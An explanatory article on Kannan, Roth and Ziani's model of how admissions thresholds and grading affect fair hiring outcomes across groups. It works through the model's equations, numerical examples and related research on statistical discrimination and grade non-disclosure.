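# Aaron Roth and co-authors on the downstream effects of affirmative action in college admissions

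## The question, the model and why group-blind admissions are not enough

Affirmative action in college admissions means considering an applicant's demographic group when deciding whom to admit. The immediate aim is a diverse entering class. Colleges seldom say what they want the policy to achieve once their students graduate and look for work. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2019) addresses that longer-term question. Sampath Kannan and Aaron Roth were computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, and Juba Ziani was at the California Institute of Technology. They circulated a preprint in August 2018 and presented the paper at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*) in Atlanta in January 2019.

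Roth and his co-authors suggest two goals a college might have. One is that students of equal ability have equal chances of getting a job, whatever group they come from. The other is that employers have no reason to consider a graduate's group. A college controls whom it admits and how it grades, but not hiring or its applicants' earlier schooling. The paper is about how far a college can achieve these goals through admissions and grading alone.

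Economists have modeled statistical discrimination since the early 1970s. In these models, an employer with no dislike of any group still uses group membership as a clue to productivity, because it cannot observe productivity directly. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace two versions of the idea. Edmund Phelps (1972) took some difference between the groups as given and worked out how an imperfectly informed employer would respond to it. Kenneth Arrow (1973) started from identical groups and showed how low expectations could create the difference. Coate and Loury (1993) developed Arrow's version in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In their model, workers who expect employers to hold them to a harsher standard have less reason to acquire skills, so the employers' low opinion turns out to be correct.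 Foster and Vohra (1992), in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, found a similar discriminatory equilibrium and pointed out that another equilibrium, without discrimination, would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Kannan and colleagues describe this work as the study of "upstream" effects, meaning how groups come to differ. They instead take the difference as given, as Phelps did, and model its downstream effects over a period too short for the groups to change.

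The paper is also closely related to two impossibility results about risk scores. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that predicts imperfectly cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in both groups (a score of 30% means a 30% chance in each), people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved a related conflict involving error rates. Both results rule out meeting several conditions together, whereas a college that reports grades can be unable to meet even one of its goals, whether or not it pursues the others.

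### The model

Each student has a type, T, a single number measuring her value to an employer. Nobody observes it directly. Within each group, types follow a normal distribution, called the group's prior, with mean μ and variance σ². The problem arises only because the two groups' priors differ in mean, variance or both.

The student first takes an entrance exam. Her score is S = T + X, where X is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has the same distribution in both groups, so the exam is imprecise but not biased. The college sets an admissions threshold β, which may differ between groups, and admits a student when S ≥ β. Kannan and colleagues also allow rules that admit with some probability, provided that a higher score never reduces a student's chance of getting in. Otherwise some students would improve their chances by answering questions wrong on purpose.

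An admitted student then earns a grade, G = T + Y, where Y is normal noise with mean 0 and variance γ², independent of the exam noise. The college chooses γ², which it can reduce by averaging more assignments and exams into the grade. It must commit to one grading policy for everyone, so it cannot grade one group more precisely than the other. In this model, the college does not change a student's type and only adds information about her.

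The last step is hiring. An employer that hires a student of type T gains T − C, where C is the hiring cost. The employer knows both priors, the thresholds and the grading policy. It sees the student's group and her grade, and it knows that she got in, but it does not see her exam score. It hires her when her expected type, given all of that, is at least C:

E[T | S ≥ β, G = g] ≥ C

Expected type rises with the grade, so the employer sets a minimum grade, g*, for each group and hires every admitted student from that group who meets it.

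### Three standards of fairness

Equal opportunity holds when students of the same type have the same chance of getting through both stages, whatever their group. The exam noise and the grade noise are independent, so for a student of type t in group i that chance is a product:

Pr(S ≥ βᵢ | T = t) × Pr(G ≥ gᵢ* | T = t)

Equal opportunity requires the product to be the same for both groups at every t. This is a fairly modest requirement, because it takes students' types at the end of high school as given and allows one group to get far fewer jobs overall.

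Irrelevance of group membership, or IGM, is about the employer's decision. It holds when, among admitted students with the same grade, the employer either hires from both groups or from neither. In symbols, for every grade g,

E[T₁ | G₁ = g, S₁ ≥ β₁] ≥ C if and only if E[T₂ | G₂ = g, S₂ ≥ β₂] ≥ C

which amounts to g₁* = g₂*. The college may need this for one known hiring cost, or for a range of hiring costs if there are several employers or if it is unsure about C. The second version is much harder to achieve.

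Strong IGM requires the employer's whole posterior, and not only its decision, to be the same for both groups:

Pr(T₁ = t | G₁ = g, S₁ ≥ β₁) = Pr(T₂ = t | G₂ = g, S₂ ≥ β₂) for every t and g

(Pr here denotes a probability density, since types are continuous.) Because grades are equally noisy in both groups, this condition is equivalent to requiring that the admitted students of the two groups have identical distributions of types before anyone looks at a grade. Under strong IGM, no later decision-maker who relies on this information has any use for the group label. Strong IGM can also be interpreted in terms of pay, an interpretation for which Kannan and colleagues thank Jonathan Roth. If competing employers pay each graduate her expected type, strong IGM ensures that two admitted students of the same type can expect the same wage.

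Much of the difficulty arises because equal opportunity compares students of the same type, which the employer cannot see, while IGM compares students with the same grade, which the employer can see.

### How the employer reads a grade

Everything else depends on how the employer calculates a student's expected type from the student's admission and grade g. Kannan and colleagues give this in Lemma 1 as a long expression in σ and γ, which is easier to follow in three steps.

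Suppose first that the employer ignores admission and uses only the group and the grade. Its belief about the student's type is then normal, with mean m and variance v:

m = (γ²μ + σ²g)/(σ² + γ²)

v = σ²γ²/(σ² + γ²)

The mean m is a weighted average of the group mean and the student's own grade. The noisier the grade, the more weight the group mean gets. So far this is Phelps's model, essentially as Fang and Moro present it, and already two students with the same grade can have different values of m if they come from different groups.

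Suppose the employer could also see her exam score s. It would move its estimate from m towards s by a fraction v/(v + 1) of the distance. The fraction is larger when the grade leaves more uncertainty (a larger v).

In fact the employer knows only that s was at least β. So it uses the average exam score among students with that grade who cleared the threshold. Given the grade, exam scores are normal with mean m and variance v + 1, and the average of the part above β is m + √(v+1) · H((β − m)/√(v+1)). Here H is the hazard rate of the standard normal distribution, its density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. For a standard normal variable, H(x) is also the average value of the variable given that it exceeds x. Moving the fraction v/(v + 1) of the way from m to that average gives

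E[T | S ≥ β, G = g] = m + (v/√(v+1)) · H((β − m)/√(v+1))

The first term is the employer's estimate from group and grade. The second is the amount added to that estimate because the student was admitted. It is always positive, and it shrinks towards zero as the admission threshold drops and admission becomes uninformative.

The result rises with β because H is an increasing function, so admission raises the employer's estimate by more when the threshold is higher. The result also rises with μ and g, because both raise m. A higher m makes the bonus smaller, since the employer learns less from the admission of a student it already expected to do well, but the bonus shrinks by less than m rises. This is because the result is a weighted average of m and the mean exam score above the threshold, with weights 1/(v + 1) and v/(v + 1), and both the mean score and the result increase with m.

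### What goes wrong with a common threshold

A natural proposal is to ignore group at admission and use the same β for everyone. This works as intended at the first stage. The exam is equally informative about both groups, so two students of the same type have the same chance of admission.

Suppose two groups have mean types 1 and 0, σ², γ² and C all equal 1, and the college admits anyone who scores at least 1. Two admitted students, one from each group, both have a grade of 1. For the student from the group with mean 1, m is 1 and the admission bonus is about 0.33, so her expected type is about 1.33. For the student from the group with mean 0, m is 0.5. Her bonus is larger, about 0.44, because her admission was more surprising, but her expected type is only about 0.94. The employer hires the first student and rejects the second, even though they have the same grade from the same college.

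The required grade, at which expected type equals C, is about 0.16 for the group with mean 1 and 1.16 for the group with mean 0. Two students whose true type is exactly 1, one from each group, each have a 50% chance of admission. Once admitted, the student from the group with mean 1 has about an 80% chance of earning the grade she needs, and the student from the other group has about a 44% chance. Their overall chances of getting a job are about 40% and 22%. So the group-blind rule fails both equal opportunity and IGM, even though the employer has no prejudice and its beliefs are all correct.

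Could the college fix this by becoming more selective? Here are the same two groups under different common thresholds:

| Common threshold β | Required grade, mean 1 | Required grade, mean 0 | Chance of a job at type 1, mean 1 | Chance of a job at type 1, mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone admitted) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 40% | 22% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.45 | 15% | 11% |

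Raising the admission threshold lowers both required grades, because admission is now stronger evidence of a student's ability. The two groups' chances of getting a job also move closer together, mainly because more of the admitted students can meet either grade requirement. But the difference between the required grades stays at exactly 1.

That is no accident of the numbers. When the two groups have the same variance and face the same threshold, μ and g enter the employer's formula only through m. There is therefore a single value of m at which expected type reaches C, the same for both groups, and each group's required grade is whatever brings m up to that value. A student from the group with the lower mean has to make up the shortfall with her grade:

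g₂* − g₁* = (γ²/σ²)(μ₁ − μ₂)

This gap does not depend on β or C, so changing the college's selectivity or the employer's standards cannot shrink it. More precise grading can, because it reduces γ², but the gap reaches zero only if grades have no noise.

Krishnamurthy and Edlin (2014), in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, had already made a closely related point about exam scores. A common cutoff removes low scorers from both groups, but a gap remains between the groups' averages. In their sample of results from the ACT, an American college entrance test, white students averaged 21.8 and black students 17.1, a difference of 4.7 points. Among students above a race-blind cutoff of 20, the difference was still 1.9 points. Similarly, in Roth and his co-authors' model, a common threshold of 1 reduces the gap in average type between the groups from 1 among applicants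 to about 0.65 among admitted students.

One remark in the introduction to Kannan and colleagues needs correcting. They write that under group-blind admissions the employer will require higher grades from a group with "lower mean or higher variance". The part about the mean is right when the variances are equal, as the gap formula shows. The part about variance is not right in general. With no admissions filter, the required grade is

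g* = C + γ²(C − μ)/σ²

If C is above the group mean, the second term is positive and shrinks as the variance grows, so the required grade falls. Higher variance raises the required grade only when C is below the group mean. For the group with mean 0 and a hiring cost of 1, raising the variance of types from 1 to 4 lowers the required grade from 2 to 1.25. The remark is still wrong when the filter is included, since with a threshold of 1 the same change lowers the required grade from 1.16 to about 0.39.

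The reason is that a good grade in a more varied group is more likely to reflect ability rather than luck, so the employer gives it more weight. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found the same pattern in Phelps's model. When two groups have equal average ability, employers expect high scorers from the more varied group to be more able than people with the same scores in the other group, and low scorers to be less able. The slip does not affect the theorems, because their proofs use the effects of the mean, the grade and the threshold on expected type but do not assume that variance always moves expected type in the same direction.

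## Admissions and grading rules that meet a fairness goal

Under a common threshold, the employer still has to choose among the graduates, and knowing their group helps. A college can avoid this by admitting only students whom every employer would want to hire. Kannan and colleagues find that this works in two settings, when the entrance exam is perfect and when the college reports no grades. The college can then meet both goals for a range of hiring costs. If the college reports grades, it can meet one goal or the other only when it knows the hiring cost exactly, and the rules that do so have some strange properties.

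### Admitting only students whom employers will hire

Suppose first that the exam has no noise, so that S = T. The college sets the same threshold for both groups, equal to the highest hiring cost of any employer. Every graduate is then worth at least her hiring cost, so employers hire all of them, whatever their grades. A student's chance of getting a job therefore equals her chance of admission, which depends only on her type.

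In the running example, with group means of 1 and 0 and a hiring cost of 1, the college admits 50% of the first group and 16% of the second, exactly the students worth hiring. If some employers have costs as high as 2, the admission threshold has to rise to 2, and the shares fall to 16% and 2%. A student of type 1.5 is then rejected, although some employers would have hired her at a profit.

No real exam is this accurate, but a college with a noisy exam can get a similar result by not reporting grades. The employer then knows only a student's group and that she was good enough to get in. Her expected type is

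E[T | S ≥ β] = μ + (σ²/√(1+σ²)) · H((β − μ)/√(1+σ²))

which is the employer's formula with infinite grade noise. It rises without limit as β rises. The college can therefore raise a common threshold until the expected type in both groups is at least the highest hiring cost. Employers then hire every graduate, and both goals hold.

In the example, the threshold must be about 1.22. A type 1 student from either group then has a 41% chance of getting a job. The college admits 44% of the group with mean 1 and 19.5% of the group with mean 0. Neither goal is about representation, and Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that a college could meet both while employers hire very few people from one group.

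Withholding grades meets the fairness goal only if the college is selective enough. Otherwise, it makes things much worse for the group the college may have wanted to help. At an admissions threshold of 1, graduates from the group with mean 0 have an expected type of about 0.92, so without grades the employer hires none of them but hires everyone from the other group. A student of type 1 from the mean-0 group then has no chance of a job, compared with 22% when the same college reports grades. For a student of type 1 from the other group, the chance is 50% without grades and 40% with them.

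A wide range of hiring costs also means the college can admit few students. If the highest cost is 2, the threshold has to be about 3.54, and the college admits 3.6% of one group and 0.6% of the other.

Equal hiring also doesn't guarantee equal pay. At the threshold of 1.22, graduates have an average type of about 1.63 in one group and 1.00 in the other, so competing employers would pay the second group less. Without grades, a student from that group couldn't show that she was worth more than its average.

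### Grade non-disclosure at business schools

Several leading business schools do something close to this, though not for reasons of fairness. US federal law bars a school from releasing a student's grades to employers without the student's permission, so students can agree to keep their grades from recruiters. Wharton's students adopted such a policy in 1994 and Cornell's did in 2018, according to Poets&Quants' *Cornell Johnson Joins Grade Non-Disclosure Ranks* (2018). For seven years Harvard barred students from showing employers their grades, but it dropped the ban in December 2005, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Harvard lets MBAs release transcripts* (2006).

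In *Grade Non-Disclosure*, Gottlieb and Smetters (2011) found that a majority of the 15 most selective MBA programs had a policy of not disclosing grades, while none of those ranked 20 to 50 did. Kannan and colleagues note that this pattern fits their result that withholding grades meets their fairness goals only at a highly selective school.

But Gottlieb and Smetters explain why top schools are more likely to hide grades without referring to demographic groups. In their model, students vote on whether to disclose grades. If grades are disclosed, each student earns a wage that reflects her own ability, and if they are hidden, everyone earns the average and nobody has a reason to study hard. A few very able students pull the average above the median, so the median student can gain from hiding her grades. With the wage distributions economists usually assume, this gap is larger at more selective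 schools, and so is support for hiding grades. Students in medicine, law and accounting have to study for a licensing exam anyway, so studying for class is less of an extra burden and hiding grades is less attractive. The concentration of the policy at top schools is therefore not much evidence for the fairness model, because self-interested voting would produce it too.

Evidence from after a school adopts grade non-disclosure is more informative. Floyd, Tomar and Lee (2024), in *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)*, studied highly ranked MBA programs and found that non-disclosure weakened the link between students' grades and the desirability of their employers. The model predicts a change in the same direction, but in the model the link disappears completely.

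One reason it might not disappear is that recruiters have other information. NYU Stern's *Grade Non-disclosure Policy* and UCLA Anderson's student agreement both exempt academic honors, and Anderson's also lets students share their undergraduate grades and standardized test scores. Test scores matter a lot here because Kannan and colleagues assume that the employer never sees the entrance exam. In the running example, a student with score s has an expected type of (μ + s)/2, so an employer who saw the score but no college grades would require a score of 1 from the group with mean 1 and a score of 2 from the other. The college could still get everyone it admits hired, but only by raising its common threshold from 1.22 to 2, which would cut the admitted shares of the two groups to 24% and 8%.

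The model also leaves out any effect of grading on how much students learn. Gottlieb and Smetters report that time spent on academics at Wharton fell by 22% in the first four years of the policy. This is a before-and-after figure from a single school, and other things may have changed too. Floyd and colleagues compared students under the policy with part-time students at the same schools who were not covered by it, as Yang (2022) explained in *New Study Explores the Role of Grades in MBA Recruiting*. They found a much smaller drop of about 4.9% in effort per course. Students under the policy also took harder courses and were 7.6% more likely to take part in extracurricular activities. Their total time on academic work was not statistically different from that of the part-timers.

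The policy may also hurt employers. Graduates covered by it stayed with their first employer for about 3.7 months less. Floyd and colleagues suggest that recruiters with less information make worse hires, but note that broader skills and networks could also make it easier for graduates to change employers.

These results cover students in general and don't show whether non-disclosure narrows gaps between groups. An experiment by Exley, Fisman and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Optional Policies and the Gender Concealment Gap*, gives some reason to doubt that it does. They asked 39 employers recruiting at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 hypothetical résumés each. The résumés had randomly assigned names and grade point averages (GPAs), and a random 10% listed no GPA. Employers were 16 percentage points more likely to want to interview a man with no GPA listed than a man with a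 3.00, a marginally significant difference, but women got no such benefit from leaving out their GPA.

The sample of employers is small, and the candidates were undergraduates, not MBA students at a school that withholds everyone's grades. Still, an employer who sees no grade must rely on beliefs about the candidate's group, as in the model. The model also assumes that those beliefs are accurate, and these employers' beliefs may not have been. At the two universities whose records Exley and colleagues analyzed, women had higher average GPAs than men. If the same was true of the applicants these employers usually saw, accurate beliefs would have favored the women.

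### Equalizing the required grade

Most colleges report grades. Kannan and colleagues prove in Lemma 3 that such a college can still achieve IGM by setting a different admissions threshold for each group, if there is one employer and the college knows the employer's hiring cost C.

The college first picks a grade, g*, that it wants the employer to require of both groups. This grade must be low enough that the employer would not hire a student with it without knowing the student had been admitted. The college then raises each group's admission threshold until the expected type of an admitted student with grade g* equals C. The employer then requires g* of both groups.

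When the variances are equal, the group with the lower mean always faces the higher admission threshold, so the college has to do the reverse of affirmative action to stop the employer from discriminating. At the same grade, a student from that group starts with a lower expected type, and the college can make up the difference only by making her admission stronger evidence of a high type.

For a required grade of 0.5, the employer treats graduates of both groups alike only because the college sets very different admission thresholds, about 0.37 for the group with mean 1 and 1.94 for the group with mean 0. The college admits 67% of the first group and 8.5% of the second. Once admitted, students of type 1 have the same chance of earning the grade in either group, but their overall chance of a job is 51% in the first group and 12% in the second, a wider gap than under the common threshold of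 1.

The other group faces the higher threshold whatever grade the college requires. The highest grade it could require is just under 1, which would mean admitting practically everyone from the group with mean 1. The other group's threshold would still have to be about 1.25.

Unequal variances can reverse this order, so that the group with the higher mean needs the stricter threshold. Suppose the group with mean 0 has a variance of 4 and the hiring cost is 3. For a required grade of 3.5, the thresholds are about 3.94 for the group with mean 1 and 1.62 for the group with mean 0. The employer gives more weight to grades in the more varied group. At a grade this high, that extra weight outweighs the group's lower mean, so the group doesn't need as strict a threshold.

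### Equal opportunity with one known hiring cost

Equal opportunity is harder to achieve, because the two groups' chances have to match at every type. Kannan and colleagues' Lemma 6 covers groups with different means and the same variance. It rules out equal opportunity unless γ = 1, meaning that grades are exactly as noisy as the entrance exam. Even then, the thresholds have to satisfy

β₁ = g₂* and β₂ = g₁*

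In other words, the exam score that the college requires of one group must equal the grade that the employer requires of the other.

The reason becomes clear from students of very high type. They nearly always get through both stages, so what has to match is their small chance of failing. If grades are less noisy than the exam, almost all of these rare failures happen at the exam. The groups must then have the same admissions threshold, and it follows that they must have the same required grade too. But when the means differ and the variances are equal, a common threshold always leads to different required grades. If grades are noisier than the exam, the failures happen mostly at the grading stage, and the argument runs the other way round to the same contradiction. (The same contradiction is behind Lemma 5, which says that equal opportunity and IGM cannot hold together for such groups.)

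If exam scores and grades are equally noisy, a student is as likely to clear a high exam cutoff and a low grade cutoff as a low exam cutoff and a high grade cutoff. So one group can face the first pair of cutoffs and the other group the second.

Kannan and colleagues conjectured that, in general, no college could meet these conditions, which would make equal opportunity impossible whenever grades carry information. The conjecture is false at γ = 1. They do not say this, but it follows from Lemma 6 with a short additional argument.

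Write h₁(β) and h₂(β) for the grades that the employer requires of each group when that group's admissions threshold is β. Both change continuously, and both fall as β rises. The college needs β₂ = h₁(β₁) and β₁ = h₂(β₂), or in one equation,

β₁ = h₂(h₁(β₁))

In the running example, as β₁ increases from very low to very high values, the required grade h₁(β₁) starts just below 1, its value when the college admits everyone, and falls without limit. The right-hand side, h₂(h₁(β₁)), starts just above 1.16, the grade required of the group with mean 0 at a threshold of 1, and rises towards 2, the grade required of that group under open admissions. It is therefore larger than β₁ at β₁ = 1.16 and smaller at β₁ = 2, so the two sides are equal somewhere in between. The same argument works for any two means, any common variance and any hiring cost.

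In the example, the solution is β₁ ≈ 1.77 and β₂ ≈ −0.37. The employer requires a grade of −0.37 from the group with mean 1 and 1.77 from the group with mean 0. In either group, a student of type 1 has a 20% chance of a job and a student of type 2 has a 58% chance. This solution is unique because at γ = 1 a change in a group's threshold always moves its required grade by a smaller amount. For the same reason, the group with the lower mean always gets the lower admissions threshold, so this rule does look like affirmative action.

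The table below compares it with the other rules. Each cell gives the figure for the group with mean 1, then the figure for the group with mean 0.

| Rule | Admissions thresholds | Required grades | Share admitted | Chance of a job at type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold, no grades | 1.22, 1.22 | None | 44%, 19.5% | 41%, 41% |
| Common threshold, with grades | 1, 1 | 0.16, 1.16 | 50%, 24% | 40%, 22% |
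| Same required grade (IGM) | 0.37, 1.94 | 0.5, 0.5 | 67%, 8.5% | 51%, 12% |
| Equal opportunity, with grades | 1.77, −0.37 | −0.37, 1.77 | 29%, 60% | 20%, 20% |

The equal-opportunity rule has serious drawbacks. The gap between the grades the employer requires from the two groups is more than twice as large as under a common admissions threshold, so the employer discriminates more openly. The college admits 60% of the group with mean 0, but the employer hires only about 9% of that group, leaving roughly five in six of its graduates without a job. The employer hires nearly every graduate from the other group, or about 28% of that group. A student of type 1 also has only half the chance of being hired that she would have if the college withheld grades and used a common threshold of 1.22.

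A college can come close to equal opportunity without meeting the requirement that γ be exactly 1. The chances of getting a job change smoothly with γ, so a college whose grades are almost as noisy as its exam can use nearly the same thresholds.

Lemma 6 also does not cover groups with different variances. For such groups, equal opportunity can hold by coincidence at any level of grade noise. Suppose the groups have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1 and 2, the hiring cost is 2, and the college admits everyone. The employer then requires a grade of 2 + γ² from both groups, because the second group's larger variance exactly offsets its lower mean, so both equal opportunity and IGM hold. But if the hiring cost is 2.1 and γ = 1, the required grades are 3.20 and 3.15, and both goals fail.

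## Why no admissions rule works when grades are reported and employers differ

The rules that work with reported grades do so only if the college knows the hiring cost exactly. In practice, graduates apply to many employers, and a college can only guess what each one needs from a hire. Kannan and colleagues therefore call a range of hiring costs "the main setting of interest" and require the college to meet its goal at every cost in the range. They prove that a college that reports grades cannot do this for either goal, however narrow the range.

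### A second employer

Suppose the college uses the thresholds 1.77 and −0.37, which give equal opportunity when the employer's hiring cost is 1, and a second employer with a hiring cost of 1.5 starts recruiting. The new employer requires a grade of about 0.98 from the group with mean 1 and 2.88 from the group with mean 0. A student of type 2 has a 58% chance of a job with the original employer, whichever group she comes from. With the new one, her chance is about 50% if she is from the group with mean 1 and 19% if she is from the group with mean 0.

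The original employer wants everyone the new employer wants, so the two groups still have the same chance of at least one offer. However, they have unequal chances of an offer from the new employer, which is more demanding.

IGM fails by much less. With thresholds of 0.37 and 1.94, the original employer required a grade of 0.5 from both groups, while the new employer requires about 1.70 from the group with mean 1 and 1.87 from the group with mean 0. The new employer's decision depends on group only for graduates with grades between 1.70 and 1.87, who make up only about 5% of each group's graduates.

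The small gap appears because a grade counts for more in the group with mean 1. Around a grade of 0.5, an extra grade point raises a graduate's expected type by about 0.41 in that group and 0.36 in the group with mean 0. Graduates of the group with mean 0 passed a stricter admissions threshold, so the employer is already more certain of their types and gives their grades less weight. The college has made the two groups' curves of expected type against grade cross at a cost of 1, but their slopes differ, so they separate on either side. At a cost of 0.5 the order flips, and the group with mean 0 faces the slightly lower grade requirement (−0.90 against −0.76).

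When the variances are equal, two employers with different hiring costs are enough to make both goals impossible. The group with the lower mean has the flatter curve wherever the two curves cross, so the curves, being continuous, can cross at most once. By Lemma 6, equal opportunity holds only if each group's required grade equals the other group's admissions threshold. The threshold is fixed, while the required grade rises with the hiring cost, so the two can match at only one cost. The paper's theorems also cover groups with different variances, but they require a continuous range of costs.

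### Why the admitted students of two groups always differ

The proofs start from strong IGM, which requires admitted students of both groups to have the same distribution of types. Lemma 4 shows that no pair of thresholds achieves this.

Let xᵢ(t) be the chance that a student of type t from group i gets in. By Bayes' rule, the density of types among the group's admitted students is xᵢ(t) times the group's prior density, divided by the share of the group that the college admits. Setting this equal for the two groups and rearranging gives

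x₁(t)/x₂(t) = K · exp[(t − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) − (t − μ₂)²/(2σ₂²)]

where K does not depend on t. The right-hand side is proportional to the ratio of the two prior densities, turned upside down. In other words, the college would have to offset the difference between the groups' applicants exactly, type by type.

Students of very high type nearly all clear any threshold, so the left-hand side approaches 1. Unless the groups have the same mean and variance, the exponent on the right contains a term in t², a term in t or both. It therefore goes to plus or minus infinity, and the right-hand side goes to infinity or zero. The two sides cannot be equal at every type.

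In the running example, the exponent is ½ − t. If the two groups are equally large, the group with mean 1 has about 4.5 times as many applicants of type 2 as the other group, and about 33 times as many of type 4. To keep the admitted students alike across the two groups, the college would have to make the mean-1 group's chance of admission, relative to the other group's, about a seventh of what it is at type 2 when the applicants are of type 4. A threshold does not do this, because it admits almost everyone of type 4.

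### From equal decisions to identical beliefs

IGM looks much easier to satisfy than strong IGM, but Theorem 1 shows that over a range of hiring costs the difference disappears.

The argument begins with Claim 7. Under IGM, an employer with any given cost in the range requires the same grade from both groups, and a graduate with exactly that grade has an expected type equal to that cost. As the cost rises through the range, the required grade rises continuously through an interval. So graduates of the two groups have the same expected type at every grade in that interval.

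Lemma 2 turns this into a statement about the whole posterior. Writing E[Tᵏ | g] for the average of Tᵏ among a group's admitted students with grade g, it gives

d/dg E[Tᵏ | g] = (1/γ²) · (E[Tᵏ⁺¹ | g] − E[Tᵏ | g] · E[T | g])

The formula follows from the normal noise in grades. The only part of the posterior that involves both g and t is the factor exp(gt/γ²). Differentiating this factor with respect to g multiplies it by t/γ², which raises the power of t from k to k + 1. The last term comes from keeping the posterior's total probability at 1. When k = 1, the right-hand side is the posterior variance divided by γ², which is the slope that differed between the groups in the two-employer example.

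If expected types agree throughout an interval of grades, their slopes agree there too, so the formula with k = 1 implies that the averages of T² also agree. Repeating the argument with k = 2 shows that the averages of T³ agree, and so on for every power. Distributions with tails this thin are determined by their moments, so the posteriors must be identical at every grade in the interval.

The last step is to remove the grade from the posteriors. Each posterior is proportional to the density of types among the group's admitted students times the density of the grade noise at g − t. The noise density is the same for both groups and never zero, so we can divide it out. The two type densities are then proportional, and since both integrate to 1, they are equal. This equality is strong IGM, which contradicts Lemma 4.

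The proof does not depend on how wide the range of costs is. Costs between 1 and 1.001 lead to the same contradiction as costs between 1 and 10, although the failure would be too small to notice in the narrow case.

If competing employers paid graduates their expected types, strong IGM would ensure equal pay across groups. The same reasoning also rules out this equal pay when grades are reported. Equal expected wages at every type would require equal wages at every grade, and by Lemma 2 the posteriors would again have to be identical. Under the thresholds 0.37 and 1.94, graduates with a grade of 0.5 earn a wage of 1 in both groups, but those with a grade of 2 earn about 1.63 in one group and 1.55 in the other.

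A college that withholds grades can equalize pay, because it has to match only one average per group. It could keep the threshold at 1.22 for the group with mean 1 and raise it to about 2.72 for the group with mean 0, so that every graduate earned 1.63. But a student of type 1 would have a 41% chance of admission in the first group and a 4% chance in the second.

### Equal opportunity over a range of costs

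Theorem 2 deals with equal opportunity by reducing it to IGM. If a student's overall chance of a job, xᵢ(t) times her chance of earning the required grade, is the same for both groups at every cost in a range, then it must also change with the cost at the same rate in both groups. When the cost rises slightly, the students who lose out are those whose grades were only just good enough. Equating these losses at each type gives

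x₁(t)/x₂(t) = k · exp[(g₂* − g₁*)t/γ²]

where k is positive and does not depend on t. The argument from Lemma 4 now applies again. For very high types the left-hand side approaches 1, while the right-hand side goes to infinity or zero unless g₁* = g₂*. So the required grades must be equal at every cost in the range. That is IGM over a range, which Theorem 1 has already excluded. (Anyone checking the printed proofs will find two slips. The exponent in Lemma 4 has the wrong sign and lacks a square on σ₂, and the last line of Theorem 2 cites Lemma 1 where it needs Theorem 1. Neither affects the results.)

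In an appendix, Kannan and colleagues show that the theorems still hold if the college admits some students at random, provided that a higher score never lowers a student's chance of admission. If the college admitted only half of one group's top scorers, the ratio of admission chances would approach 0.5 or 2 instead of 1, which is still neither zero nor infinity. The only exception is the trivial case in which the college admits nobody, so every student has the same zero chance of a job.

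The result requires the condition that a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance of admission. Suppose the college admits an applicant with score s with probability exp(−(s − 1)²/2) if she comes from the group with mean 1, and exp(−(s − 3)²/2) if she comes from the group with mean 0. The admitted students of both groups then have normally distributed types with mean 1 and variance 2/3. Strong IGM holds, and no employer benefits from knowing a student's group, whatever its hiring cost. But this rule violates the condition, because an applicant from the first group is certain to get in with a score of 1 and has only a 14% chance with a score of 3.

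### How close a college can get

The theorems rule out only exact fairness, which is a severe requirement here because the contradictions come from students of extremely high type, who are very rare. Kannan and colleagues end the published version by asking whether a college can achieve approximate fairness, keeping the ratio between the two groups' chances of a job close to 1 for students of the same type or with the same grade. They also ask how equally a college can represent the two groups for a given ratio.

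The employer's formula implies that the grades required of both groups fall without limit as a common admissions threshold rises, until almost every graduate meets them. A college that reports grades can therefore bring the ratio for students of the same type as close to 1 as it likes, for any bounded range of hiring costs and for all students above any chosen type. The table shows this for students of type 2 and the employer with a hiring cost of 1.5. Each pair of figures gives the group with mean 1 first.

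| Common threshold | Share admitted | Chance of a job at type 2 | Ratio of chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 24% | 60%, 28% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 24%, 8% | 44%, 28% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8%, 1.7% | 15.5%, 13.2% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.7%, 0.2% | 2.3%, 2.2% | 0.97 |

This does not contradict Theorem 2, because at any threshold the ratio is still far from 1 for students of very low type, who have almost no chance of admission. The main objection to a high threshold is that it excludes most students and makes representation less equal. At a threshold of 4, the college rejects about 98% of type 2 students, and its admission rate for the group with mean 1 is about seven times its rate for the other group, compared with about twice at a threshold of 1. Separate thresholds might work better, but the best trade-off between equal chances and equal representation is still unknown.

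A ratio is a poor measure for students with the same grade. The employer either hires at a given grade or does not, so even the smallest difference between the required grades makes the ratio zero for some students. The share of graduates who fall between the two requirements, such as the 5% in the two-employer example, is more informative.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower and colleagues (2017) had already made progress on an approximate version of the problem, in which the shortfalls at each stage multiply. If qualified applicants from one group have 90% of the other group's chance of passing each of two stages, they have 81% of its chance of passing both. The calculation assumes that the first stage judges applicants on the quality that matters at the last, which Bower and colleagues call "a bit troublesome". That assumption holds in the college model, where the exam measures the same type that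 employers value. But a common threshold already makes the admissions ratio exactly 1, so the whole shortfall in the table arises at hiring, which the college does not control.

Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, describe their model as "very close" to this one in structure, but in theirs a firm can achieve equal opportunity exactly. Applicants are either qualified or unqualified, and the firm chooses how likely people from each group are to advance after passing or failing a test. In one example, every qualified applicant from group A passes the test but only 80% of those from group B do. The firm can equalize their chances by advancing everyone from B who passes and 80% of those from A who pass. This works because the firm has to equalize only one probability across the groups, a qualified applicant's chance of advancing, and because a regulator requires it to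 do so. Blum and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a firm with expensive interviews might interview only applicants from the group whose passers were more often qualified.

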